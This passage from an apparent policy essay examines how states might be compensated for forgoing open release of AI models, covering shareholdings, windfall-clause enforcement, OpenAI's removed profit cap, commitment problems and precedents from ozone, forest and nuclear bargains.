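The AI Growth Bond began as a British proposal, described by Huang and Manning, in which citizens would buy bonds to finance their country's AI industry. The bonds would earn a fixed return, and the scheme would also provide an "AI dividend" for citizens and public projects. Dennis and colleagues discuss an international version, in which a fund run by a public body or a group of governments would buy shares in companies that make chips or AI systems and distribute the dividends across borders. The fund would gain value as the AI companies did, so it would have the most to pay out when AI was disrupting people's livelihoods the most.

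However, the companies would give nothing away, because the fund would pay for its shares. Suppose governments borrowed $1 trillion at 4% interest and earned 7% a year on AI shares. They would have $30 billion a year left to distribute, or less than $4 for each person in the world. If the shares fell by 30% in one year, the governments would bear the $300 billion loss. To pay a releaser state, they would have to put its dividend ahead of everyone else's.

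In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Nick Bostrom, who first proposed the windfall clause, suggested a different way to include foreigners. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Companies would develop it under their home government's rules, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in those companies. Any one country, even a rival power, could own a large part, perhaps up to 20%.

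Bostrom compares this with a project owned by the American government, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. Share ownership is also very unequal, and people in poor countries would own few shares, but their governments or charities could buy shares for them.

The voting rights are the most useful part of the plan for a bargain over open release. Bostrom imagines three kinds of share that earn the same profits but carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes. Anyone could buy the first kind, while the other two would be only for citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI. That framework could include a promise not to release models openly.

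Suppose a state owned 20% of the company in ten-vote shares, the founders held 1% in thousand-vote shares, and everyone else had ordinary shares. The state would have

(20 × 10) ÷ (20 × 10 + 1 × 1,000 + 79 × 1) ≈ 16%

of the votes. If it let a developer publish a forbidden model, its shares could become ordinary ones, and its votes would fall to about 2%. It would keep its share of the profits, so the penalty would matter only to a government that valued its say in the company.

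Owning shares in closed developers might discourage a state from allowing open releases, even without a formal penalty. If China owned 20% of a closed developer worth $2 trillion, and a free Chinese model would cut that developer's value by a tenth, releasing the model would cost China $40 billion. China would also profit from any customers the developer gained once open releases stopped. But China could sell its shares before the release, unless the agreement forbade it. China would also take the same loss if a French company released the model, even though China had kept its word.

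For the shares to count as payment, someone would still have to give them to China or sell them at a discount. Under Bostrom's plan, China would buy them at full price, so it would not be paid. Selling China $400 billion of shares at half price would amount to paying it $200 billion, and the other shareholders, or whichever government compensated them, would bear that cost.

Bostrom does not expect shareholdings to make America's rivals abandon their own AI projects at present. He thinks shareholdings might slow those projects a little, and might do more if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was extremely dangerous. Shares could do more to discourage open release, which is easier to give up than an AI project. But China would still worry that Washington might withhold the best closed models, however many shares China owned.

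### What the home government could do to a foreign owner

Owning a share in an AI company has advantages over waiting for a foreign government to send money. The owner does not need a new vote in Congress each year or a profit above some threshold. It can also sell the share, which will be worth much more if the company becomes extremely valuable.

But the company's home government makes the law that protects the share, and it could tax the dividends more heavily. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised taxes on investors, including governments, from countries whose taxes the House considered unfair to American companies. Congress removed the provision before the bill became law.

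A government could also dilute foreign owners without singling them out. If Congress passed the Sanders bill, a foreign state's 20% stake in an AI company would fall to 10%, and American investors' stakes would halve too. In a serious dispute, the home government might freeze the shares altogether, as Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022. China might be unable to buy the shares in the first place. A US government committee reviews foreign investments and can block a purchase or limit the buyer's votes.

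Bostrom expects AI companies to be tempting targets for governments, since they may make huge profits while people blame them for lost jobs. He wants the home government to promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. Rich and powerful Americans who owned shares would have a reason to oppose a seizure. The company could keep some of its data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the home government seized the company.

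His most drastic safeguard would give several countries digital keys to the company's American data centres. If nine countries held keys and the machines needed regular messages from at least four of them, any six could shut the machines down by staying silent. This would strongly deter a seizure, but it would also let foreign governments switch off some of the most important computers in the United States. Congress seems unlikely to agree to that.

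According to Algon (2025), in *Open Global Investment*, critics doubt that even the United States could credibly promise to leave foreign investors alone. Bostrom replies that strong demand for American bonds shows that investors still trust the country to honour its financial commitments. Bond demand is fair evidence about ordinary debts in ordinary times, but weaker evidence about how Washington would treat a Chinese stake in its leading AI company during a crisis over Taiwan.

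If the shares could not be frozen, China would go on collecting dividends even after its developers had published a forbidden model. A custodian in a third country could hold the shares and withhold dividends only if there were a forbidden release, but it could not prevent Congress from taxing the company or diluting its shares. If Congress did either, China's remedy would be to let its developers publish again, a threat that would be effective only while they could still build models near the frontier.

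## Can a promise of future AI profits be believed?

Unlike a share in an AI company, which a state would hold from the start, a windfall pledge is only a promise of later payment. A releaser state would have to stop its developers from publishing models years before any money was due, so it would want to know what it could do if the firm refused to pay.

### What a court could order

A firm that breaks a contract usually has to pay the other side damages, enough money to put it where it would have been if the firm had kept its promise. In *England & Wales & Windfalls*, Bridge, who examined the windfall clause under English law as a law student, doubts that damages would be adequate. The lack of remedies is among his greatest worries, and he warns that it could make the clause practically unenforceable. He thinks other common-law countries, whose rules are broadly similar, probably have the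 same problem.

A windfall pledge is much harder to enforce if the firm breaks it before the profits arrive. If a firm has already made windfall profits and withholds the money, a judge can calculate the debt from its accounts. A firm that wants to escape the pledge would do better to act earlier, for example by selling its most promising AI system to a company that never signed. The distributor, the organisation due to receive the windfall money, could then claim only for a lost chance of future payments.

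English judges estimate such chances and award damages in proportion. If a judge accepted that the sale had deprived the distributor of a 10% chance of receiving $240 billion, the award might be $24 billion. But judges award nothing for a chance they consider "remote speculation", and they may see the prospect of a company earning more than 1% of world output that way. The distributor would also need technical documents and internal messages to prove its case, and the firm would hold most of them.

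A court can instead order *specific performance*, which means making the firm do what the contract requires. English courts rarely order it when damages would be adequate, and they may think damages adequate for a broken promise to pay money. They do not order it for someone who gave nothing in return for the promise, or when it would force the firm to break a contract with a third party who acted in good faith. An honest buyer of the AI system could therefore keep it.

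### When breaking the promise is cheaper

*Efficient breach* means breaking a contract because the expected penalty is less than the cost of keeping it. Suppose a firm owes $240 billion for one year, the sum due on profits equal to 2% of gross world product. If it refuses to pay, it expects to spend $1 billion on lawyers and face a 50% chance that a court will make it pay in full. The expected cost of refusing is then $121 billion, about half of what the firm owes.

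| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Pay | $240 billion |
| Refuse | 0.5 × $240 billion + $1 billion = $121 billion |

Refusing saves the firm $119 billion on average. On these figures, it should refuse unless it thinks its chance of losing in court is above 99.6%. Bridge acknowledges that his version of this choice leaves out the firm's reputation, its employees' goodwill and the political risk of defying the public. Those losses could be large, but in this example they would have to exceed $119 billion to change the decision.

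A 50% chance of escaping the pledge seems too high for a firm whose published accounts show a windfall, but it is more plausible for a firm that moved its best technology elsewhere years before.

Doubling the damages would remove the saving, since a 50% chance of paying $480 billion has the same expected cost as paying $240 billion for certain. But English courts won't enforce a penalty that is out of all proportion to the injured party's legitimate interest.

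Bridge suggests several fixes but has doubts about most of them. A panel of experts, rather than a judge, could estimate the lost chance, and courts rarely overturn such decisions. But the firm would push for experts sceptical about AI, and it would know more about its own prospects than any of them. The contract could also state that both sides consider a windfall a realistic possibility, so that the firm could not later call it speculation. Bridge thinks a court would probably reject that clause as a penalty.

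Bridge has more confidence in bans on particular manoeuvres. A firm might have to give a day's notice before transferring its AI technology in exchange for another company's shares, so that the distributor has time to ask a court to stop the deal. A general duty to act in good faith would cover unforeseen tricks, but English judges tend to read such duties narrowly. He also recommends promising shares of a special class instead of cash. Since nobody can buy an equivalent on the market, a court is more likely to order the firm to hand them over.

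### A state has something to offer in return

A charity may give nothing in return for a windfall pledge. English courts enforce such a promise only if the parties have signed it as a deed, a more formal kind of document, and even then they will not order specific performance. A releaser state would avoid this problem because it would forgo open release in exchange for the money. Heavy damages should also be easier to defend, because a government whose developers had given up $40 billion of business a year would have an obvious interest in getting paid.

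A state that was promised a share of future profits would still have to collect it from a foreign firm. Bridge expects firms to choose the law of their home country because their lawyers and the local judges know it best. To collect from an American developer, the Chinese government might have to sue in Delaware or California, perhaps during a trade war. Even if China won, Congress could ban the payment, or the president could block it with sanctions.

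The contract could instead send disputes to arbitrators in a neutral country. Most countries have agreed by treaty to enforce foreign arbitrators' decisions, so China could try to seize the many data centres or bank accounts a global AI company would have elsewhere. But courts can refuse to enforce a decision that violates their country's public policy, and America's allies might be reluctant to help China take an American company's property.

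### Loopholes worth trillions

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Jan Leike argued that it would be extremely hard to write a contract today that could withstand the search for loopholes a firm could fund with a windfall. He saw no evidence that the legal system would hold up. He imagined a firm making $11 trillion a year, which could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for that year alone. If drafting the contract had cost $10 million, the firm could outspend the drafters a million to one.

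Leike looked for precedents and found no close ones. When McDonald's sued two campaigners for libel in 1990, it spent several million dollars while they spent about £30,000, a ratio of less than a thousand to one. The campaigners lost, though the judge upheld some of their claims.

Leike called his numbers made up, and his $10 trillion is too high for the clause O'Keefe and colleagues drafted. Under their schedule, a firm earning $11 trillion would owe about $2 trillion, so it would have no reason to spend more than that on escaping the clause. And once it has hired the best lawyers and searched every document, another billion dollars is unlikely to change the verdict. Even so, the firm might need only one loophole to avoid paying, and $2 trillion is 200,000 times the drafters' budget.

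O'Keefe and colleagues try to close three of these loopholes. They would bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries together, so that a firm could not assign its profits to a parent or subsidiary that has not signed. A firm might also try to pay the windfall to shareholders as dividends before the distributor could claim it. American law forbids this, because companies must allow for their debts before they pay dividends.

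A firm could also sell the AI system that earns the windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price counts as profit, so the clause applies to it. If the system is worth $3 trillion to the firm, selling it for $2 trillion makes the shareholders worse off, and directors who agreed to the sale would be failing in their duty.

This works if everyone knows what the system is worth. Bridge describes a large shareholder who privately believes that one division has an 80% chance of producing a windfall soon. The shareholder pushes the firm to sell the division to a second company for shares in that company, and the firm passes those shares to its own investors. If the shares are worth $100 billion at the time and the firm has little other profit that year, it stays below the clause's $115 billion threshold and owes nothing. The second company later earns $2.3 trillion a year but also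 owes nothing, because it never signed the clause.

To undo the sale, the distributor would have to prove what the division was really worth and that both companies had acted in bad faith. A court would recognize a shell company set up for the purpose, but a sale to a large buyer with its own business would be harder to challenge.

O'Keefe and colleagues expect other loopholes to remain. They also recognise that a firm with a windfall would be among the most powerful organisations in the world and might bribe or threaten judges. They suggest choosing a court with a wide reach and making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees, which would help with the imbalance that worries Leike. The firm might also have to share any AI that would give it an advantage in the lawsuit.

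### Why a firm might want to keep its word

A firm has less reason to look for loopholes in a windfall clause if it benefits from the clause. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses an earlier model of a race to build transformative AI to examine when firms would benefit.

Each firm in the race has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is c − s, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster, which would leave every firm with nothing. *Enmity*, e, measures how much worse a firm considers a rival's victory than its own. At 0 the two are equally good, and at 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

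When firms know one another's capabilities, the winner chooses a safety level of

s = Δ / e (but never more than 1)

where Δ is its lead in capability over the next firm. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster.

Under a windfall clause the winner gives away a share τ of the prize. Firms care somewhat about where the money goes, and *donation enmity*, d, measures how much they dislike giving it away, again from 0 to 1. Losing becomes less painful because the winner keeps less, so the firms behave as if their enmity were

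e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

If they pledge half the prize and d is 0.4, enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.31. The winner's safety rises to 0.64, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 36%. If the whole prize is worth 1, the winner's expected payoff also rises, from 0.4 to 0.51, because it is more likely to survive to enjoy what it keeps.

Bova and colleagues find that firms gain from such pledges in a wide range of cases, and gain most when the race is dangerous. They also conclude that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead. But they acknowledge that a firm with a lead of at least e would choose full safety anyway. For that firm, the clause only costs money. In their main example, two firms have capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, and e is 0.5. The probability that the leader is ahead by at least 0.5 is then (1 − 0.5/2)², or 56%. A firm far ahead of its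 rivals is also the most likely to earn a windfall.

The model has one winner, and the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so Moonshot and DeepSeek would have to be persuaded as well as the American companies. The model also assumes that the winner pays. In the example, the winner of a race that ended safely would keep the equivalent of 0.8 by paying and 1 by refusing. Bova and colleagues respond that firms have so much to gain from the clause that they would look hard for credible ways to commit themselves. That may be true, but the model does not show that they would find any.

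### The cap that OpenAI removed

OpenAI made a promise much like the windfall clause, then withdrew it before any money was due. In 2019 it created a company to raise money from investors and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in. Any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. A year later, O'Keefe and colleagues cited this "capped-profit" structure as a precedent for the windfall clause.

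OpenAI loosened its cap on investors' returns before abandoning it. In 2023 it reportedly decided to let the cap grow by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a limit of 100 times the investment would rise to more than 600 times after ten years and more than 3,800 times after twenty.

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped claims with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion. A tax filing put it at $167 billion at the end of 2025 ($140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares), according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

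The stake's value has almost certainly grown since. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) puts the whole company at $1.25 trillion in November 2026. A 26% holding would then be worth $325 billion, though the Foundation's percentage may be lower now because OpenAI has issued shares to new investors.

Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, presents the change as good for the public. He writes that the nonprofit still controls the company and that its shares give it "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The shares also gain value as the company succeeds. Altman had argued in May 2025 that the cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors.

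Critics of OpenAI's restructuring plans included nonprofit lawyers, Nobel laureates and Elon Musk, who had helped fund the original organisation. They argued that a duty to make money for investors would clash with OpenAI's mission of safety and public benefit, according to *Is OpenAI's new foundation a $180 billion distraction?*. The attorneys general of California and Delaware approved the final version with conditions but acknowledged concerns about conflicts of interest and the board's independence, the Chronicle of Philanthropy reports.

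The critics' case is strongest for the very large profits meant to be shared under the cap. Suppose the capped investors could have claimed up to $1 trillion in total and would have been paid first. The table excludes the warrant.

| Total paid out over the company's life | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Foundation's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
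| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

So Taylor has a point that the Foundation does better with shares if OpenAI is moderately successful. But if OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the public would have lost $6.4 trillion by the exchange, and the warrant would return only part of that loss.

The OpenAI Foundation has so far given away little of its wealth. It awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025, according to Slashdot. In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion over the following year, according to Fortune (2026), which is 0.6% of its $167 billion. An American private foundation of the same size would have to spend roughly $8 billion a year, but the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation.

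OpenAI removed the cap partly because it needed capital. SoftBank, the Japanese investor leading a $40 billion funding round in 2025, could have cut the round to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. A firm that has signed a windfall clause could face the same pressure from investors.

A firm bound by a windfall clause would have more trouble giving in to that pressure. OpenAI's cap was part of its own structure, and the people the cap was supposed to benefit had no contract they could enforce. Under a windfall clause, the distributor would be a party to the contract, and the firm could not change it without the distributor's consent. A releaser state that wants to rely on a pledge should therefore insist on signing it, instead of trusting a company's constitution or a charity that the company's directors help to run.

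### Why a stronger state cannot bind itself

A government, rather than a firm, could promise the money and tax its AI companies to raise it. But no court can force a powerful government to pay. Congress can override a treaty with a later law, and spending that a previous Congress promised still needs its approval.

The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why this can ruin a bargain that would benefit both sides. Suppose one country is growing stronger than its neighbour. Both would do better to divide what they are arguing about than to fight over it. But in ten years the rising country will be able to demand a larger share, and nothing it signs today can prevent that. Its neighbour may therefore attack while it still has a chance of winning.

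In 2003, the economist Daron Acemoglu made a similar argument about politics within countries. The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain freely and enforce their contracts will reach an efficient outcome, whoever has the legal rights at the start. Acemoglu argued that governments often choose wasteful policies, even when everybody could gain from a better deal, because rulers control the courts and police that would enforce the deal. If citizens pay a ruler to give up some power, the ruler can take that power back. If the ruler gives up power first in return for a pension, the new rulers can stop paying it.

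China would be in the position of the ruler who gives up power first. Chinese developers would lose foreign customers and the outsiders who now improve their models, while American companies took over the market. After some years, China would gain less from releasing models openly again, so the United States could offer it less not to.

Suppose China would gain $40 billion a year by allowing open release, and other countries would pay up to $100 billion a year to prevent it. After ten years of restraint, the lost users and partners would leave China with only $15 billion a year to gain from publishing. The payers could then cut the payment to just over $15 billion, and China would still do better to accept. Over 20 years, ignoring interest, it could expect at most

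10 × $100 billion + 10 × $15 billion = $1,150 billion

from the agreement. Publishing throughout would bring it 20 × $40 billion, or $800 billion, so an agreement is possible if the payers are generous in the early years. If China's position collapsed after only two years, the most it could expect would be

2 × $100 billion + 18 × $15 billion = $470 billion

and it would refuse, even though restraint was still worth more to the others than it cost China.

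Robert Powell, another political scientist, showed in 2006 that bargains generally break down when power shifts quickly and by a large amount. If it shifts slowly, the rising side can make concessions along the way to compensate the other for its future weakness. This makes AI a worrying case, because a leading developer might pull far ahead within a year or two if its models did most of its research.

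### What the power to publish is worth

A charity that does not receive its promised windfall money can only go to court. A state that agreed to stop open releases can also let its developers resume them, which gives it some protection against broken promises by firms as well as governments.

The firm that was thinking of withholding $240 billion earns $2.3 trillion a year. Suppose a free Chinese model would reduce that by a tenth, or $230 billion. If China responded to a broken promise by allowing the release, refusing to pay would cost the firm an expected $121 billion in court and $230 billion in lost profit, or $351 billion in total. The firm would do better to pay the $240 billion.

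The threat is weaker against a firm that is far ahead, because few of its customers would switch to a much less capable model even if it were free. But a single firm would probably have to be far ahead to earn 2% of the world's output. China could therefore lose much of its power to punish a broken promise by the time the largest payments were due.

China could have its developers keep training models and hold the weights in reserve, threatening to publish them. The weights would lose value over time as defenders fixed the flaws those models could find and newer models overtook them. China would have to keep paying for new models, with fewer customers to cover the cost. And if a French company published an equally good model, the threat would give China almost no leverage.

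Carrying out the threat could also hurt China. A model that helps amateurs make a virus is as dangerous to China as to the United States, so Washington might not believe that Beijing would allow its release. Beijing could more credibly threaten to release an ordinary coding model. American software companies might fear that release, but other governments would pay much less to stop it.

China can also carry out the threat only once for each model. If a payment arrived six months late because of a budget dispute in Congress, China could not publish the weights as a warning and then withdraw them when the money came.

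### Cash, escrow and shares

If the payer paid in advance, the releaser state would not have to trust the payer's promise, but the payer would have to trust the state's promise not to release models openly. The payment would also be limited to what the payer could raise today, whereas a windfall pledge is attractive because it might one day be worth far more.

With *escrow*, the payer gives the money to a third party, who hands it over only when the recipient has done what it promised. Countries that distrust each other have used this method. Under a January 1981 agreement, Algeria's central bank held almost $8 billion of Iranian assets that the United States had frozen. The bank released the money after the 52 American hostages had left Iran, and much of it went to repay Iran's debts to banks.

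Algeria had to confirm only one event, on one day, whereas an escrow agent for a deal on open release would have to judge year after year whether a state was still keeping its promise. Escrow also protects the state only up to the amount on deposit. Guaranteeing ten years of payments at $40 billion a year would require a deposit of $400 billion at the start. Few legislatures would leave that much in a foreign account, and a firm cannot deposit a windfall it has not yet earned.

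Shares let a state receive part of the value of future profits now. The OpenAI Foundation's holding was worth $140 billion at the end of 2025, even though OpenAI was still losing money. The nonprofit had never received anything under the profit cap. Courts are also more willing to enforce a promise to hand over unusual shares than a promise to pay cash. O'Keefe and colleagues list an ownership stake among the ways to make a powerful firm keep its word.

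But a firm's directors can reinvest its profits for decades instead of paying dividends, and a state that held non-voting shares could do little about it except sell. The firm's home government could still tax, dilute or freeze the holding. A state could reduce that danger by selling some of the shares early, but it would own less of the company if the windfall came.

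## What happened when states were paid to hold back?

Nobody has paid a state to stop releasing AI models openly, but governments have tried comparable bargains over oil, chemicals, forests and nuclear warheads. In each case a state held back, or offered to, in return for money or guarantees from other countries. The oldest dates from the early 1990s, so there has been time to compare what the payers promised with what they delivered.

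### Ecuador's oil

In 2007 President Rafael Correa offered to leave 846 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park, in the Ecuadorian Amazon, if the rest of the world contributed at least $3.6 billion, or about $4.26 a barrel. That was half of what Ecuador would lose by not drilling, according to a case summary from the Convention on Biological Diversity. The UN Development Programme set up a trust fund for the money in 2010, and Ecuador promised larger donors a refund if a later government drilled. Compliance would have been easy to check, because an oilfield needs roads, rigs and a pipeline.

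Ecuador wanted the first $100 million by the end of 2011. "Plan B would be to extract the oil if the money does not arrive," Vice-President Lenín Moreno told reporters, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference on Yasuní-Ishpingo-Tambococha-Tiputini Initiative in Ecuador*. The Ecologist's *Project to leave oil in ground under Yasuní park reaches $300m* reported more than $300 million in pledges and gifts, though most wealthy governments had declined to contribute. But by August 2013, when Correa called off the offer, the international fund had received only about $11 million and a national fund another $2 million, together less than 0.4% of the target. The fundraising campaign had cost $7.3 million.

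Ecuador caused some of its own problems. According to the campaign group Amazon Watch, the government at first gave donors one year to find close to $4.5 billion, which they thought impossible. Critics also accused Ecuador of holding the world to ransom. Germany's development minister, Dirk Niebel, refused to pay into the fund because he did not want to set a precedent of paying governments for doing nothing. His objection would also apply to paying a state not to publish an AI model.

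The state oil company began pumping in 2016. In August 2023 about 59% of Ecuadorian voters chose to stop drilling in the block, and the government began closing wells a year later, although foreigners had paid almost nothing. The vote could still protect the oil left in the ground, but a vote held seven years after the open release of an AI model would come too late to protect anything.

### The ozone fund

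The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited CFCs, the chemicals in refrigerators, foams and spray cans that were damaging the ozone layer. Developing countries objected that rich ones had done most of the damage and were now asking them to buy more expensive substitutes. So in 1990 governments created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries their "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of doing without CFCs.

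Suppose a refrigerator factory must spend $1 million to switch to another coolant, but would have spent $300,000 replacing worn-out machines anyway. The fund pays the $700,000 difference. The factory's owner cannot demand a share of what the ozone layer is worth to everyone else. In the earlier example, a releaser state would lose $40 billion by holding back, while other countries would gain $100 billion. The same rule would set the payment at $40 billion, so only the size of the loss would be open to negotiation.

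The Multilateral Fund's first budget, for 1991 to 1993, was $160 million, and donors promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined. From 1994 to 2023, each three-year budget was between $450 million and $573 million, according to the fund. Governments adopted a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026, but only about $526 million was to come from new contributions. Most of the rest came from the previous period, under UNEP's *Decision XXXV/1*. The fund has made $4.5 billion in grants to 144 countries, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*.

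A panel of experts estimates what developing countries will need, governments negotiate a total, and donors split it according to a scale based on their contributions to the UN. The panel published its estimate for 2027 to 2029 in May 2026, and governments were due to negotiate the budget that November, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026).

In 1999 the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund agreed to pay China $150 million, in yearly instalments, to close its CFC factories by 2010. Each instalment depended on checks of the previous year's production, and China stopped almost all production in 2007. This is the closest precedent for paying China to stop supplying something, and American taxpayers covered part of the cost. But the sum was small, the money passed through a fund with many donors and recipients, and American officials did not see CFCs as a field in which the United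 States had to stay ahead.

Money was only one of the incentives. The ban on trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty had helped persuade India to join, and chemical companies already had substitutes to sell. Once a factory was converted, its owner also had little reason to convert it back, so the fund could stop paying for it.

Cheating did occur. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals, had been rising since about 2012, and a later study traced roughly half or more of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. The breach went undetected for about six years, but the gas escaped gradually, so stopping the cheats still prevented most of the harm they could have done.

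### Norway's payments to Guyana

Forests are a closer parallel to open release in one respect, because a country that has left its trees standing can still fell them next year. Under REDD+, a UN framework, rich countries pay poorer ones to limit deforestation. In 2009 Norway promised Guyana up to $250 million over five years. The payment would shrink if Guyana lost more than 0.056% of its forest in a year and stop at 0.1%, according to *Guyana*, a page from Norway's climate and forest programme, NICFI. Norway paid for a satellite monitoring system and made its own assessment before each payment.

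*Evidence that a national REDD+ program reduces tree cover loss* (2019), by Anand Roopsind and colleagues, compared Guyana, which was paid to limit deforestation, with a "synthetic" Guyana, a statistical blend of similar countries that received no such payments. Guyana lost 35% less tree cover than the synthetic version between 2010 and 2015, even though high gold prices encouraged mining in the forest. After the payments ended, tree cover loss more than doubled.

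Guyana's forestry commission disputes the second finding. Its sharper satellite images show low deforestation in 2016 and 2017, and it attributes the apparent jump largely to trees that died in a severe El Niño, according to Mongabay's *Guyana refutes findings that deforestation skyrocketed after REDD+ payments stopped* (2019). Both sets of images show low losses in 2018. The economist Tim Laing also doubts that the money caused the restraint, because little of it was spent in Guyana while the scheme ran. The case for annual payments is therefore weaker than the study suggests, but the dispute doesn't show that a single payment would have worked better.

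The money also moved slowly. When Norway had paid out about $150 million, $80 million of it was held in a separate account, according to the Norwegian government's *Norway and Guyana reconfirms collaboration on climate and forests*. A hydropower project that was to use some of the money fell through. In 2019 the two governments agreed that Guyana had met its commitments and that Norway would pay the remaining $50 million or so.

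By the end of 2025 the fund for Guyana had received $113.7 million, with no more expected, according to the World Bank's *Guyana REDD-Plus Investment Fund Trust Fund Financial Report*. The World Bank, the fund's trustee, had earlier reported that $70.8 million of unpaid Norwegian contributions had been cancelled. NICFI puts Norway's total support, inside and outside the fund, at about 1.5 billion kroner, which is $150 million at ten kroner to the dollar and considerably more at the exchange rates of the early 2010s. A state negotiating a payment in another country's currency should probably agree on the exchange rate as well.

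### Norway's payments to Indonesia

Norway promised Indonesia $1 billion in 2010. Indonesia stopped issuing new licences to clear primary forest and peatland for palm oil and timber across an area that initially covered 69 million hectares. The two governments eventually agreed that Indonesia had avoided 11.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2017, and that Norway owed $56.2 million at $5 a tonne.

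The money had still not arrived in September 2021, when Indonesia ended the agreement. Indonesian officials complained that Norway had shown "no goodwill" and had added requirements, Euronews (2021) reported. Arild Angelsen, a Norwegian economist, said in Devex's *Why Norway's $1B agreement to protect Indonesia's forest failed* that Indonesia thought the recipient should decide how to spend a payment for results. But Norway was paying from its aid budget, whose rules required it to track how the money was spent. Paying states not to release AI models openly would run into the same problem if the money came from an aid ministry.

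*Carbon emissions reductions from Indonesia's moratorium on forest concessions are cost-effective* (Groom, Palmer and Sileci, 2022) compared forest inside the protected area with similar forest outside it. By 2018 the ban on licences had saved at most 150,000 hectares of forest, about 0.2% of the area it covered, and had no measurable effect on peatland. The ban was weak partly because district governments could reclassify land, which often then went to companies with licences. The emissions reductions were still cheap for Norway, whose $56 million would have bought several years of them at less than $1 a tonne.

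Groom and colleagues are more critical of how the two governments measured success. The governments compared deforestation in 2017 with the average for 2006 to 2016, but deforestation varies from year to year with the weather, fires and the price of palm oil. A country could therefore earn money in a wet year without doing anything to reduce deforestation.

A new agreement in 2022 worked better. Norway paid the overdue $56 million within weeks, announced another $100 million in 2023 and later added $60 million. The total is $216 million, and the partnership now runs to 2030, according to NICFI (2025). NICFI reports that the $60 million covered 12 million of the 237 million tonnes Indonesia had saved over the period. Paying for all of them at $5 a tonne would have cost nearly $1.2 billion, more than Norway's original pledge. Indonesia accepted about a twentieth of the full amount, so it evidently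 had other reasons to protect its forests.

### A fund meant to last for ever

Brazil launched the Tropical Forest Forever Facility in November 2025 to replace pledges of this kind with investment income. Governments and foundations would lend it $25 billion, and private investors another $100 billion. The fund would invest the money, pay the investors and give the rest to countries with tropical forests, up to $4 a hectare each year. Satellites would measure deforestation, and a country with an annual rate above 0.5% would get nothing, according to SWP's *The Tropical Forest Forever Facility and Its Role in International Forest Finance* (2026).

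Each cleared hectare costs a country $400 or $800 of its payment. A country with 100 million hectares of forest could earn $400 million a year. If it cleared 0.5% of them, or 500,000 hectares, it would lose half of that money at the lower rate and all of it at the higher one. Because the penalty grows steadily from the first hectare, a government that has cleared some forest still has a reason to stop.

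The payment may be too small to prevent much deforestation. Clearing a hectare for cattle or soybeans earns hundreds of dollars a year, according to Project Drawdown's *What to know about the Tropical Forest Forever Facility from COP30*, so countries may concentrate on protecting remote forest that nobody was about to clear.

By November 2026 Brazil had cut its first goal for the fund to $50 billion, including $10 billion from governments and foundations. The fund had pledges of $7.8 billion, of which only $88 million was new money from that month's forest summit, according to Carbon Brief's *Forest funding pledges fall short* (2026). Indonesia will invest its $1 billion once Brazil has moved forward with its own contribution. Norway will lend up to $3 billion, but only if the total reaches $10 billion by the end of 2026 and Norway's share is no more than 20%.

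Norway's second condition widens the gap from $2.2 billion to $3.2 billion. At a total of $10 billion, Norway could lend only $2 billion of the $3 billion it pledged, so the other donors would have to provide $8 billion, and they have pledged about $4.8 billion. Such conditions protect a donor from paying alone, but they can also leave every donor waiting for the others. The forest countries may get their first payments in 2028, and those could be smaller than planned, according to Mongabay's *Brazil's forest fund faces a slow takeoff at COP30 despite initial support* (2025).

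### Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads, the third-largest stock in the world. Moscow kept the launch codes, so Ukraine could not readily fire the warheads, which would also have been expensive to maintain. Ukraine still wanted something in return for giving them up. In 1993 its officials estimated that disarming would cost about $2.8 billion, and they also wanted binding security guarantees.

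In January 1994 the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed on a staged exchange. Over the first ten months Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads, and Russia would send back fuel for nuclear power stations containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The United States advanced Russia $60 million so that fuel deliveries could start. It also offered Ukraine at least $175 million towards dismantling, which it doubled in March. Ukrainian observers could watch Russia take the warheads apart. The last warheads had left Ukraine by June 1996.

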